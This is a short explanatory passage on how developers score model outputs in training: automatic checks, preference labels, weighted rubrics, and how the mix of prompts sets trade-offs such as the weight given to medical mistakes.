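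For tasks with a right answer, developers can use automatic checks instead of labelers, such as running tests on code or comparing a math answer with the correct one. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as the option for tasks with no right answer, such as deciding which of two poems is better. Zhao and colleagues credit automatic checks with the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use. A check that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure penalizes all mistakes equally, as the 0-1 loss does, unless the developer gives some tasks more weight.

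A scoring rubric can show how much worse one mistake is than another on the same prompt if its author awards points according to how much each requirement matters. An answer to a medical question might lose eight points for a wrong dose and one for poor formatting. But if every rubric totals ten points, the scores don't reflect how much each prompt matters, because a perfect answer to a trivial question earns as much as a perfect answer to an urgent one.

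The mix of training prompts also affects the trade-offs. Because training maximizes an average over prompts, doubling the number of medical questions roughly doubles their influence. A developer who does this because they consider medical mistakes serious is adding a judgment that the labelers' choices do not contain.
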